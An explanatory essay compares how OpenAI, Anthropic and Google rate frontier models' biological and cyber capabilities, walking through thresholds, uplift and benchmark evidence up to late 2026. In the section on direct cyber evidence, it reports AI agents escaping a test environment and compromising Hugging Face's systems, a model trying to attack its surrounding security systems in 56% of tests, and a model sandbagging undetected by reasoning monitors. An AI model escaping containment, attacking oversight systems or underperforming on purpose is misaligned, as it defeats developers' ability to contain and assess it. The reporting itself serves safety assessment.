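# Do frontier AI models' biological capabilities warrant the same high-risk rating as their cyber capabilities?

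## What do the ratings mean, and do the levels match across biology and cyber?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. The best-known ones come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a contract, explain how a virus enters a cell or spot a flaw in a web server. That breadth is much of what customers pay for, but it also creates the safety problem, because knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher or a network defender can also help someone who wants to do harm.

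Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous capabilities, rate it in each field, and publish the results in a system card, the document that accompanies the model. The fields include biology, which companies usually treat together with chemistry, and cybersecurity (cyber). As of November 2026, OpenAI rates its flagship Critical for cyber, the company's top rating, and High for biology, the next one down, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic has formal levels for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyber.

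It is easy to read this as a ranking of dangers, with hacking first and pathogens second. The published definitions don't support that reading.

### Uplift, and why the lines exist in advance

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model's help than with only the other resources available to them. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the textbook, but one that works out why an experiment failed may give a lot, since that is normally the job of an experienced colleague.

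Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 1,000 people with some training would succeed at a dangerous project using a library and a search engine, and that 6 in 1,000 would succeed if they also used an AI model. The model triples their chances, though 994 in 1,000 still fail. Both descriptions are correct, and two people can disagree about how alarming the result is simply because they focus on different ones.

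The size of the uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, compares the model with unlimited use of the tools that existed in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline in its threshold for novel weapons. Fixing a date matters because if developers compared each model with whatever else was on the market that month, every rival's release would shrink the measured uplift, and the industry as a whole could become dangerous without any one model crossing a threshold.

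Companies also make the month-by-month comparison when they assess marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that already posed by other models, tools and published knowledge. When marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, in addition to the chief executive.

A threshold is a capability level, defined in advance by a developer, that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. One reason to define it early is that good safeguards take months to build and test. The other is that a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to play down a worrying test result, and a definition written years before makes that harder. OpenAI first published its thresholds in December 2023, well before its models came near them. It explained in *Responding to the next frontier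 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it wanted a guide for spotting progress and planning its response.

The wording of a threshold is fixed, but people still have to argue about whether a given set of test results meets it. Anthropic concedes that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, describes the determination as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

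### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy once it happens. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Biology and cyber both qualified under these same criteria.

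Each field has two levels that call for safeguards. High is for capabilities that significantly increase existing dangers. Critical is for capabilities that present a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

In these definitions, a zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of a flaw. A hardened target is a carefully defended system. Misalignment means that a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. "CDC Class A" is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's class for the most dangerous biological agents.

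| | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| High: what the model can do | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond unlimited use of 2021's tools, in creating known biological or chemical threats | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the search for, and use of, flaws that matter in real operations |
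| High: the harm OpenAI fears | More likely and more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents | A much greater volume of the attacks that already happen, enough to upset the balance between attack and defence |
| High: what OpenAI must do | Secure the model; put misuse safeguards in place before outside release | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company |
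| Critical: what the model can do | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new CDC Class A agent; or, connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human stepping in | With tools, finds zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits with no human stepping in; or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
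| Critical: the harm OpenAI fears | Millions of deaths, with few defences available to society | Catastrophe caused by a single actor, for instance through military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| Critical: what OpenAI must do | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security | The same |

Chemistry shares a category with biology but has little influence on the rating. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritises biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole category. Nuclear and radiological threats were in the same category until version 2 of the framework moved them to a list of topics for further research. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary that objects to several other changes in that version, accepts this one because it considers biology by far the biggest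 of the four threats.

These definitions date from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI was still using them in November 2026. In May 2026, it wrote in its post introducing the governance framework that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August, when one of its models was possibly at Critical for cyber, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. When it settled that model's rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it applied the 2025 definition of Critical cyber almost word for word. In late September it was still drafting rules for its newer training practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate evaluations for High and for Critical biology. The changes OpenAI made in 2026 were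 to its practice around the levels, above all to how it contains and monitors models during training.

OpenAI reused the same descriptions as "Tier 2" and "Tier 3" in its governance framework, which it wrote to satisfy California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. But that framework defines serious risk as starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. Nearly identical wording is therefore now tied to two different thresholds for harm, one far lower than the other.

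### Anthropic's two thresholds, and Google DeepMind's

Anthropic's biology thresholds are similar to OpenAI's but not identical. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic defines the lower one, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This is close to OpenAI's High but a bit more demanding, because OpenAI's definition covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also includes using it.

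CB-2, which Anthropic reworded in May 2026, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it when it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from the best programmes. Without AI beyond that of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to get from design to deployment. A model crosses CB-2 if it can fill that specialist's place and the result could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse.

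OpenAI's Critical level for biology does not require such a team. A model reaches it by helping an expert develop a dangerous novel threat, or by running the full cycle alone on a threat that is already known and regulated. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Anthropic's, so a statement such as "no model has reached the top level for biology" means little unless it specifies which company's level it refers to.

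Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyber. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has a section on each of four categories: sabotage by misaligned AI systems, automated research and development (mainly AI research), known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. Cyber skills matter indirectly. For example, a model attempting sabotage might plant or exploit security flaws, and the company has to stop hackers from stealing the model. But the core list doesn't cover hacking by ordinary criminals or states with the model's help. Anthropic describes the list as a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks, meaning existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and other research. The lack of a cyber threshold reflects the policy's scope and is not evidence that Claude, Anthropic's model, is bad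 at hacking.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", including one for helping people with low to medium resources with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and one for helping with high-impact cyberattacks. Both definitions depend on whether the help adds expected harm on a severe scale, so DeepMind comes closest of the three companies to using a common measure for the two domains. DeepMind uses "critical" for any level that calls for action, so the term is not equivalent to Critical at OpenAI.

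### Why the levels are not on one scale

Go back to OpenAI's table and look at who is doing what. At High, the biology definition is about a person. Somebody with a basic technical background is trying to create a known threat, and the rating depends on how much the model improves that person's prospects. The cyber definition has no such person in it. It is about what the model can automate and how well defended the target is. (The governance framework does bring people in, describing the model as giving substantial uplift "to small organizations", but the automation still carries the definition.)

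This affects what counts as evidence. Testers can have a model attack a hardened system in a closed environment to see whether it can break in unaided. But to find out whether a model helps a novice more than the tools available in 2021, they need novices, or some stand-in for them, and a comparison group.

The step from High to Critical also differs between the two fields. In cyber, it mostly means harder targets, more novelty and less human involvement, so a model that keeps improving at hacking will reach the two levels in order. In biology, the person being helped changes from a novice to an expert, and the thing being made changes from a known threat to a novel one. A model might not reach these levels in order, because it could be excellent at helping an expert design something new and still be of limited use to a beginner who can't keep a cell culture alive. A model can also meet the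 definition of Critical biology if it and its equipment do everything, which is more like the progression in cyber. But that requires laboratory hardware, and the cyber definitions have no equivalent requirement.

It isn't obvious whether the Critical level is harder to reach in biology or in cyber. Both cyber routes leave people almost nothing to do beyond setting a goal. The first biology route is less demanding in that respect, because a trained expert can still do a great deal. But the expert has to end up with a new agent in the most dangerous class, which is a very high bar.

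The cyber rating also covers misbehaviour by the model itself, whereas the biology levels mainly concern people misusing it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is because, by OpenAI's own account, a model that is good enough at hacking and can act alone for long stretches might get around the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI uses to track every other risk. A cyber rating is therefore partly a judgement about whether OpenAI can contain its own model.

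The general definitions of the levels do match across fields, as OpenAI probably intended: High means more of an existing danger, and Critical means a new kind of danger. But calling a danger new in kind doesn't specify how much harm it could do or how likely that harm is. The ratings can therefore show that a model has crossed a qualitative line in cyber and hasn't been found to cross one in biology, without showing that the cyber line is the more dangerous one to cross.

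### Rating a capability and rating a risk

The High and Critical ratings describe what a model can do, not how much danger the world is in. That danger depends on things that no test of the model can measure: how many people would try to misuse it, how many of them would get past the safeguards, how many of those would succeed, and how much harm a success would do.

A model's capability and its risk can differ widely, as some more invented numbers show. If 10,000 attempts at digital theft each have a 1 in 100 chance of success, and each success causes $1 million in losses, the expected loss is $100 million. If five attempts at a pandemic weapon each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each success kills a million people, the expected toll is 5,000 deaths. Most people would worry more about the model in the second case, even though it is much less useful to its user.

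Anthropic's February report contains a real example, in which the threat that Claude Opus 4.6 could help with less got the higher risk assessment. For known weapons, tests showed that the model, then the company's most capable, had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge. Anthropic had its stronger protections in place and assessed the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, it judged that the model could not yet give uplift to well-resourced teams. It listed no protection beyond continued monitoring of capabilities, and it assessed the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". These assessments are coherent because a novel weapon could do far more harm, Anthropic considers that whole threat model inherently uncertain, and there were fewer safeguards against it.

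OpenAI draws the same distinction with the term "residual risk", which means the probability and scale of harm that remain once safeguards are in place. It can sell a model rated Critical if it believes the residual risk is acceptable. A model with a high rating can therefore pose little risk, while one rated low can be dangerous if its safeguards are thin or the tests missed something. OpenAI acknowledges that tests can miss things by treating the results of a single round as a lower bound on what a model can do.

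Ratings can also be precautionary. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also says that passing certain tests does not establish that a model has reached the level. Two models with the same rating may therefore have very different evidence behind them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cyber, and on 1 September it announced that it believed Astra met the definition, making it the first OpenAI model at that level. A "High" rating in biology could likewise mean either that OpenAI believes the model meets the definition or that it cannot rule this out.

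### Same label, or same treatment?

Asking whether biology deserves the same rating as cyber may mean asking whether any model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical for biology, as Astra does for cyber. The answer depends on facts about novel threats and unaided laboratory work. The severity of a pandemic doesn't affect it, because OpenAI already took that into account when it wrote the definition.

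Or they may be asking whether companies should restrict biological capabilities as tightly as hacking when deciding who gets access, what the filters block and whether to delay a release. Here the size of the harm matters a great deal, along with the number of likely attackers, the strength of the safeguards and how much the restrictions would hinder legitimate science. A person could be sure that no model is at Critical for biology and still want tighter controls there than in cyber, because a single successful biological attack could kill so many people. OpenAI's framework allows this, because the safeguards it lists for a High rating are a minimum.

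The consequences of a rating differ from company to company. Under the 2025 text, a Critical rating in biology would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified matching safeguards. This has come up only in cyber, where OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September. Anthropic's planned response to a model that crosses CB-2 is milder. The company plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider set of uses, and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to such threats. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt much tougher security at that point, roughly enough to keep well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but it does not commit to meeting that standard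 alone.

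## How are the leading models rated today, and why did cyber move ahead?

In the summer of 2025, AI companies worried more about biology than about hacking. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) listed biology as the area of highest concern because the model's abilities there significantly exceeded those of human experts. Outside testers found that Grok 4 was still worse than a human professional at carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish.

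By November 2026, OpenAI was rating its best models one level higher in cyber than in biology, and Anthropic and Google had each given cyber defenders first access to a new model. The change took a little over a year.

| Date | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 has crossed its threshold, and applies stronger protections | – |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as High | – |
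| February 2026 | – | OpenAI treats a model as High for the first time |
| April 2026 | – | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations |
| June 2026 | Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as CB-1, but not CB-2 | Anthropic puts cyber safeguards on Fable 5, the version for general use |
| August 2026 | – | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| September 2026 | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but not CB-2 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical |
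| November 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol High; Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 below CB-2 | OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical |

### Biology came first, as a precaution

Neither company had proof in 2025 that its model had crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic concluded from its weapons tests of Claude Opus 4 that it could not rule out that the model provided enough uplift to require stronger protections (*System card*, 2025). It released the model in May with those protections, which it called AI Safety Level 3.

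OpenAI did much the same. It later recalled that in June it had set out the extra safeguards, testing and security it was preparing because its models were getting close to High in biology. In July, it treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High without firm evidence that the model met the definition.

Companies had a practical reason to act on suspicion. Trials with novices take a long time, and a company would have to delay the release until the results came in or release the model without knowing them. Applying the safeguards early avoids that choice, though it inconveniences biologists somewhat if the suspicion is wrong.

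Both companies have since used firmer language about biology. OpenAI was still "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology in 2026, but in November it "determined" that the GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold. Anthropic "treated" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in June, and by September it judged that Mythos 5.1 has them. The companies may only have reworded a standard sentence, but writing that a model "has" a capability commits a company to more than writing "we can't rule it out". Calling the biology ratings purely precautionary was accurate in 2025 but no longer is.

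The doubt is now about the next level up. Anthropic called its June decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also introduced protective measures for both thresholds, although it thought the model had reached only one. The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* takes this as a sign that companies already make many of their real decisions before a model clearly crosses a threshold, and proposes intermediate warning levels to guide them.

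### Cyber went from High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026, seven months after it had done so for biology. Its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, were High in both fields. Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and produce pieces of exploits, but OpenAI said the models did not rate higher in cyber because these two failed in tests to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves.

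Astra, the next model, did not have that limitation for long. After a few days of strong test results in August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It confirmed the rating 25 days after announcing this, and put the model on sale that same week despite the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.

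On 17 November, eleven weeks after first using the rating, OpenAI gave it to two more models. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's determination that both are Critical for cyber and High for biology. GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated High for AI self-improvement, and is the first model at that level that the company has released externally.

Biology, meanwhile, has been at High for sixteen months.

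Anthropic's record is harder to compare because the company has no formal cyber threshold, but its release decisions partly show how it judges the risk. In April 2026 it considered Mythos Preview's hacking skills dangerous enough to restrict the model to organisations that would use it to secure important software. Since June, it has sold one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in both cyber and biology, while organisations with a good reason to work in either field can apply for Mythos. The smaller Claude Opus 5 has the same biology rating as that model, at CB-1 and below CB-2.

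The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Fable restricts both biological and cyber uses, although a customer who compared only the formal ratings would conclude that Anthropic takes biology seriously and ignores cyber.

### What the other developers publish

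Google's results are easy to misread because it has more levels than OpenAI. It sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level to signal that a model is getting close. In April 2026, Google DeepMind also added a lower set of "tracked" capability levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. A headline saying that a Google model had "reached a cyber threshold" would therefore be true, but it would mean much less than OpenAI's announcement about Astra.

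Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the critical levels for both cyber and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, and outside organisations tested it in both fields. For CBRN, Google also assessed the model against the tracked levels and looked for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

Google followed Argon on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced it as the company's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity skills. Google gave it to cyber defenders first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Anthropic had done something similar with Mythos Preview six months earlier. Both decisions are better evidence of which risk each company thought was urgent than a label would be.

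xAI publishes assessments too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has sections on weapons, cyber and harmful manipulation, under a framework of the company's own. Meta has published a safety report for its Muse Spark model, with at least one cyber result in it.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, is the clearest case of a company that published no such tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers and found no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1 model. The comparison dates from July 2025 and doesn't cover the company's later releases. Without published tests, outsiders have to find out for themselves what the model can do, usually after anyone who wants it already has it, so the lack of a rating is not equivalent to a low one.

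### What earned Astra its Critical rating

OpenAI based the rating on three kinds of evidence, each of which makes up for a weakness in the one before.

The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark on which Astra scored 100%. It consists of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to build a working exploit for it with the software's normal protections switched on. Scoring has 16 levels, and a model reaches the top one only if it can make V8 run arbitrary code.

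A perfect score on a public test of known flaws could overstate the model's ability, because the flaws are old and the model may have read about them during training. This problem, called contamination, affects almost every public benchmark. OpenAI therefore built a second test in the same style from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently, between June and August 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded in running its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used much less text to do so.

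During that second test, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them as part of an attack. OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers. The test was meant to measure only whether the model could exploit flaws that somebody else had found. Astra couldn't have remembered these two, because they had never been written up anywhere.

For the third kind of evidence, experts had Astra look for flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, without giving it a list of known ones. It found new flaws in both and turned them into complete attacks. In the browser, opening a single file let the model run commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. The GPT-5.6 models had failed at this part.

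Astra scored lower on another benchmark, ExploitGym, at 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. But nobody has filtered ExploitGym's 898 flaws for whether an attacker can use them to take control, and its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% allow it. If 65% is the ceiling, Astra managed about two thirds of what was possible, which is still well short of perfect. A score of 100% on ExploitBench, by comparison, covers only 41 flaws in one piece of software.

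OpenAI's definition calls for working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. The model clearly broke into the systems OpenAI gave as examples on 1 September, but these were a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, which strictly speaking isn't many. OpenAI was generalising from a few very hard targets to the rest. That seems reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended software there is, but it is a judgement that a critic could contest.

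### How large was the jump?

Companies have an incentive to describe a new model as a breakthrough, even a frightening one. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, some sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating the model's capabilities. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests and had not caused any catastrophe. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviews the public evidence on whether they were right.

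It separated finding a flaw from building an exploit for it, two skills that people tend to conflate. An attacker needs both, but a model can improve at one without improving much at the other.

To track how well models build exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and plotted models' scores over time. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, which would not have reached its score until around November. The uncertainty is wide (the 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months), but even three months is a real jump. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

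The sceptics had been misled partly because several tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the older benchmarks, so those benchmarks couldn't distinguish between them. The difference appeared on newer, harder tests.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview arrived. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as an elite security researcher. But Anthropic was also giving out up to $100 million in credits for people to look for flaws, and a search that large would find more of them whichever model people used.

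Epoch AI found some reason to think earlier models could have done much of the same work. The best example is curl, a very widely used and heavily audited program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview and its predecessors were all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantage in this area was probably a lower rate of false alarms, which saves human experts time.

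Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, was only modestly better. On one test that counts a run only if the model completes the entire attack, Epoch AI lists Mythos 5 at 36.7%, Mythos Preview at 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 16.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, saw the same pattern. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 to completing half of them by 2025. The institute's later *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, one of the institute's two simulated networks, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

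### Why the cyber evidence is so direct

In a cyber test, the model carries out the attack itself, rather than answering questions about it or writing a plan for an expert to grade. For example, it breaks into a browser on the tester's isolated machine, so nobody outside is harmed.

The tester also finds out immediately whether an attempt worked. ExploitGym hides a string that a model can read only if it has taken control, so a model that produces the string has almost certainly succeeded. A second check covers whether it used the intended flaw. CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to make software crash, reruns each attempt on a copy with the intended flaw repaired. If that copy also crashes, the model must have exploited something else, and the attempt doesn't count. A tester can repeat these tests hundreds of times in a day and compare models.

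Biology has no equivalent, because a company can't ask a model to help make a pathogen and then see whether people fall ill. It has to use substitutes, such as written questions, expert reviews of a plan, or harmless laboratory work, and then argue about how well each predicts the model's ability to help make a dangerous pathogen.

I don't think cyber is ahead only because it is easier to prove, since cyber tests were just as direct in 2025 and the models failed them. Grok 4 fell short of a human professional, and a year later GPT-5.6 Sol still couldn't finish an attack on a hardened target, but Astra could. The models got much better at hacking, and the tests showed it within days. If models had improved as much in biology, it's much less clear that anyone could have told so quickly.

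These tests are safe only if the models stay contained, and more capable models need stronger containment. In an earlier incident, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working through ExploitGym got out of the test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. It later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it couldn't solve its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

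Direct evidence of a capability is also more reliable than a failed test because models can sandbag, or fail on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so without being noticed by the systems monitoring its reasoning. Sandbagging can't have made Astra's Critical rating in cyber too high, because that rating rests on things the model did, and a model can't fake a working exploit. But the decisions to keep models below Critical and CB-2 in biology rest partly on what models didn't do, so sandbagging could have made those ratings too low.

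## What do biology tests taken by the model alone show?

The cheapest way to study a model's biological abilities is to test it without a human user. Testers set questions or computer tasks and grade the model's work with a program or a marking scheme. Developers can repeat these tests for every new model, which they can't do with trials on human participants. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High for biology in September 2026, it relied partly on four question sets of this kind.

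### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, published in 2025. It has 322 questions on practical virology, many of them about why an experiment went wrong. PhD-level virologists, including some PhD candidates, wrote and peer-reviewed the questions. They wanted questions that nobody could answer with a web search, so many require tacit knowledge, which people learn in the lab and rarely write down. SecureBio chose dual-use methods, which serve legitimate research but could also help someone cause harm, and left out overtly hazardous material.

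Each question describes a situation in a laboratory, sometimes with an image, and lists between four and ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio gave 36 virology experts the questions in their own sub-areas and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as its indicative threshold for this test.

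The marking explains much of why the experts averaged only 22%. Suppose that a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time. The chance of getting all six right is 0.78 to the sixth power, or about 22%. A model that judges each statement correctly 92% of the time would score about 61%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but they show that the gap between 22% and 61% could come from a smaller, though still big, difference in accuracy on each statement.

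Models had already passed the expert average by June 2025, according to Ho and Berg's analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025). In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and became the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored about 54% and GPT-6 Astra 57.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached about 61% in November, putting it at the top of the chart with Claude Opus 5.5, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

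Some of this could reflect skill at taking tests, since models can learn to spot patterns in how people write wrong answers. SecureBio therefore made a second version, VCT-v2, that is more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on this version, so the shortcuts SecureBio removed probably don't explain the result.

### Better at virology, worse at rare knowledge

SecureBio has three companion tests, which it has not made public. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. World-Class Biology has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and the model must write its own answers rather than choose from a list.

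| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.0% | about 54% | 57.8% | about 61% |
| Human pathogens | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% | slightly above GPT-6 Astra |
| Molecular biology | 56.2% | about 60% | – | below GPT-6 Astra |
| World-class biology | 53.2% | 67.6% | 61.6% | below GPT-6 Astra |

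GPT-6.2 Astra scores far above the median expert on all of these tests, but it doesn't consistently outperform earlier models. SecureBio judged the results mixed and saw no sudden leap in biological ability. Scores on World-Class Biology have fallen with each of OpenAI's last two flagship releases.

Small differences between the columns don't mean much. The table gives GPT-5.5 53.2% on World-Class Biology, but SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts it at roughly 59%, about nine points below Sol's 68%. The two GPT-5.5 scores differ by about six points, which is twice GPT-6.2 Astra's gain on the virology test. The April score was for a pre-release version, and the settings may also have differed.

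Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's models went from failing against hardened targets to breaking into them unaided. SecureBio's published biology scores for the same two models show no comparable jump. They rose by about four points on one test, barely moved on another and fell by six points on a third. Either biological ability grew much more slowly than cyber ability, or exams are a poor way to detect the kind of growth that matters. SecureBio warns that a model's usefulness can jump while its scores rise slowly. That happened with coding agents, which became widely used as soon as they were good enough for many real jobs. Nobody knows what biology score would correspond to such a point.

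### Multi-step work on a computer

In the tests described so far, the model only has to answer questions. SecureBio also runs tests in which the model must plan, write code and use specialised software. In one of these, ReproBAIT, the model gets published papers about a biological AI tool and has to rebuild the tool from scratch. A score of 100% means the copy works as well as the published original.

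GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, so at least one of its copies beat the original. SecureBio got these results from a safeguards-off model, a version without the usual refusals and filters. In September, it had compared the two previous models on the same six tasks: GPT-6 Astra recovered 83% of published performance and GPT-5.6 Sol 69%. (SecureBio's earlier report had given Sol an average of 82%, which is another reason not to compare scores across reports.)

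These results are impressive and matter because someone who couldn't build such a tool could now get a model to do it. But building one is largely programming, which these models do best. The tool's predictions may be wrong, and somebody still has to test them in a laboratory.

Even full marks can leave that question open. Another SecureBio test measures whether a model can get past the checks that companies run on DNA orders. GPT-6 Astra, again with safeguards off, produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that fully met both of the test's criteria. But SecureBio's own experts raised concerns about the answer's efficiency and reliability, and were unsure whether it would be feasible in practice. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on this test, at 69.8% against 72.8%.

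### Routine laboratory work

In November 2026, OpenAI published BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw data from real experiments. OpenAI says in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that it made the benchmark because existing tests often use charts and images that scientists picked for publication, while everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese-language article, OpenAI developed the tasks with Ligo, a biotech company that designs enzymes, and they include photographs of gels and bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI acknowledges that models still fall short on this everyday work.

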